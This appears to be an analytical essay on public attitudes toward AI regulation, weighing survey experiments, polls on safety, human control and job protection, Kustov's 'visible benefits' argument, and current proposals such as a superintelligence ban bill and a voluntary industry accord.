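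The analysis doesn't compare occupations, so it can't show whether accountants object to AI tax returns more than taxi drivers do. People's comfort with AI is also a weak guide to what regulation they want, because someone who would never let a chatbot do their taxes may not mind if a neighbour does.

In the seven-country survey of December 2025 in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI and chose one proposal from each pair. Three pairs covered the workplace, three policing and three warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people from harm or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

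Focusing on safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to 56%. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so the aim could not affect those choices. In the other 57%, the gap must have been about 21 points (12 ÷ 0.57), which means people chose the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time and the innovation proposal roughly 40%.

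The preference for safety was about equally strong for AI in policing, warfare and the workplace, but other preferences depended on the use. People wanted governments rather than firms to write the rules for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference about who should write them for the workplace. They favoured international rules most for warfare. This suggests that the public would accept common safety requirements for all AI, with different regulators for different uses.

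People also agree more about the aim of regulation than about who should be in charge. Averaged over the three uses, the preference for governments over firms was only about a quarter as large as the preference for safety. Americans, Britons, Chinese and Germans preferred governments, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Similarly, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 American voters favoured careful development but agreed little on who should regulate it.

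The prediction about occupations has therefore passed only an indirect test. Support for regulation in the seven countries didn't differ between broad occupational groups, but the study varied the type of rule, not the job AI would take over. Nobody appears to have tested whether lawyers accept AI in nursing but reject it in law.

If governments followed the preferences in the March poll, they might require a doctor to approve a diagnosis and an adviser to approve an investment, and leave proofreading unregulated. Such rules would protect many doctors' and advisers' jobs, whether or not that was their purpose. But like rules based on moral objections, they would do little for proofreaders and others whose tasks are dull and carry little risk.

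### What would reduce opposition?

The four positions on what drives opposition to AI imply different answers. For the first two, the difference comes down to how far money can repair the harm that people expect. In simplified form:

opposition = *a* × own uncompensated loss + *b* × other people's uncompensated losses + *c* × harm that money can't repair

If worry is mostly personal, *a* is large. A translator promised her full income if she lost her job would then have much less reason to oppose AI, provided she trusted future governments to keep paying. If worry is mostly sociotropic, paying her does nothing directly for the many opponents whose own jobs are safe.

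Compensation might also reduce sociotropic opposition. A retired teacher who worries about what will happen to young programmers might feel reassured if the government supported them, which is the effect of *b*. Compensation fails only with people who worry about something else, such as dangerous systems, concentrated power or the decline of human skills.

Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it, though that figure is probably too high because the question mentioned no downsides. Income support would not address either concern. It might not satisfy workers whose jobs are at risk either, since in the experiment by Anelli and colleagues, seeing AI do their own work didn't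 change people's views on redistribution.

If the threat is symbolic, the most effective rules would be those that keep people in charge. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, and 86% of voters in the June survey wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But people may want an off switch simply because they fear for their safety, which is a realistic threat. Support for a rule that only a person may lead a funeral or mark a child's essay would be better evidence of symbolic concern, but the polls on human control didn't include questions about such rules.

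When Magistro and colleagues offered people eight responses to automation in 2022, limits on skilled immigration and on trade were the least popular, even among people who had read only about job losses. This counts against the claim that anger turns on foreigners, which implies that AI will increase demand for such limits. Averages can hide a minority with strong views, but a government that responded to AI by cutting skilled immigration would be choosing one of the remedies people liked least.

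If people take their views on AI from their parties, Republicans and Democrats should move apart once leaders take clear sides. Trump has argued against slowing AI because China might gain an advantage, yet in a June survey 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, as did 82% of Democrats. The widest gap in the survey was over restricting exports of AI software and hardware, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported. The questions didn't mention Trump's position, and the gap on standards could widen if Republicans came to see them as a Democratic policy.

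### Kustov's argument about visible benefits

Alexander Kustov, who studies why opponents of immigration care more about it than supporters do, has also proposed a way to reduce opposition. Interviewed by Juenke in *Good Chat* about his 2025 book *In Our Interest*, Kustov describes most voters as "altruistic nationalists". They will help others even if it leaves them somewhat worse off, but put their compatriots first. Much of their opposition to immigration is conditional, because they would accept more immigration if they believed it was good for their country.

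Kustov thinks governments can create that belief only by adopting "demonstrably beneficial" policies, whose advantages most voters can see without being told, and not by praising immigration. The main example is admitting highly skilled workers, which majorities in most countries support however researchers word the question. When such policies succeed, voters trust the government more and then give it more freedom to admit other people, including refugees.

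Kustov's model is Canada, which selects many immigrants with a points system designed to find the workers it needs. Kustov argues that this makes it harder for politicians to demonise immigrants there than in Sweden. But a comparison of two countries can't isolate the effect of policy. Canada is also protected by oceans, and nearly all of its land border is with one country, so it has had more control over who arrives. And Canadians have become less welcoming since 2023, which suggests that trust can decline even under a points system.

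Part of the argument applies well to AI. In the 2022 experiment, people judged automation fairer when it made products much cheaper, a benefit that needs no explanation. The experiment also supports Kustov's doubts about messaging, since more favorable news about automation made people think it was fairer but didn't change the policies they wanted. By this logic, a government that wanted to increase support for AI would do better to shorten hospital waiting lists with it than to advertise its promise.

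However, a government can admit an engineer and refuse a labourer, but the same AI model can help a doctor read a scan and replace the clerk who books the appointment. To select the beneficial uses, the government would have to regulate each one, which is harder than checking applicants at the border. Voters may not distinguish between uses either. In Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The only way to reduce immigration's salience as a political problem*, Kustov says that people group very different kinds of immigration together, so a crisis over one kind turns them against the rest. Attitudes to AI may follow the same pattern. In the March CBS News poll, people who wouldn't let AI handle their money or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose its use in military analysis.

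Low public trust is another difficulty. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll before the 2026 midterms in which 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, little changed since 2023. According to Gallup (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% a year earlier. These figures are consistent with Kustov's view that bad policy causes distrust. But a government would have to deliver its first visible successes without much public trust.

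Researchers could test directly whether Kustov's argument applies to AI. A health service might introduce an AI system in some randomly chosen regions before others, and pollsters could then compare opinion between the two groups. If the argument holds, people in the first regions should become more favourable to AI, including its uses outside medicine. If they approve only of the medical system, each use of AI will need public support of its own.

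### Three current proposals

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the strictest of the prominent proposals. According to Reason magazine (November 2026), it would ban AI that surpasses humans or shows certain early signs of doing so, and pause development of advanced AI. Reason argues that the bill would make some existing systems illegal.

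Support for the bill would depend on the alternatives. In June, people easily preferred a ban on more powerful systems to no regulation, but they preferred standards to a ban by three to one. Voters might also resist a law that took away tools they already use. A narrower version would probably be more popular, because many people say companies should prove they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it. In November, Casar named a ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress. People who worry about dangerous machines have reason to support that ban, but it would do little for a bookkeeper whose job existing software can do.

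The White House has taken a voluntary approach. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed in a September accord with Trump to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They are due to have minimum standards for their internal controls a month after that deadline.

Outside auditors would partly provide the independent standards that 86% of Americans supported in Quinnipiac's poll. But voters in the June survey preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many people may doubt promises that those leaders can withdraw. The deadlines also address only safety, so protecting workers, the public's other main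 priority, would require another policy.

City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, published an article arguing for resisting restrictions and building a "pro-AI majority". It proposes "diffusionism", or giving as many people as possible access to AI's abilities. It cites a study in which an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve 14% more problems an hour, and the least experienced 34% more. If AI helps beginners most, it could let small firms and people without credentials compete with established rivals.

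The article builds its majority from groups identified by the polling firm Echelon Insights. Two groups that like AI make up 30% of voters. A third, educated and slightly cool towards AI, would bring the total to 42%. The remaining votes would have to come mainly from "Passive Youth", a younger and more female group that makes up 18% of voters and is sceptical of AI. Even if everyone in the other three groups joined, a majority would need more than 44% of Passive Youth (8 ÷ 18).

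Recent trends make that difficult. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026. Young people also use AI more than any other age group, so they have already had much of the access that diffusionism promises.

City Journal is closest to Kustov's view when it says that supporters of data centres must offer communities tangible local benefits. But it lists licensing schemes, along with moratoria and punitive taxes, as products of hostile politics, whereas the June survey suggests that rules can win support for AI. The share of voters who chose allowing a local data centre over banning it was 21% when no AI rules were on offer and 47% when safety rules and job protections were included.
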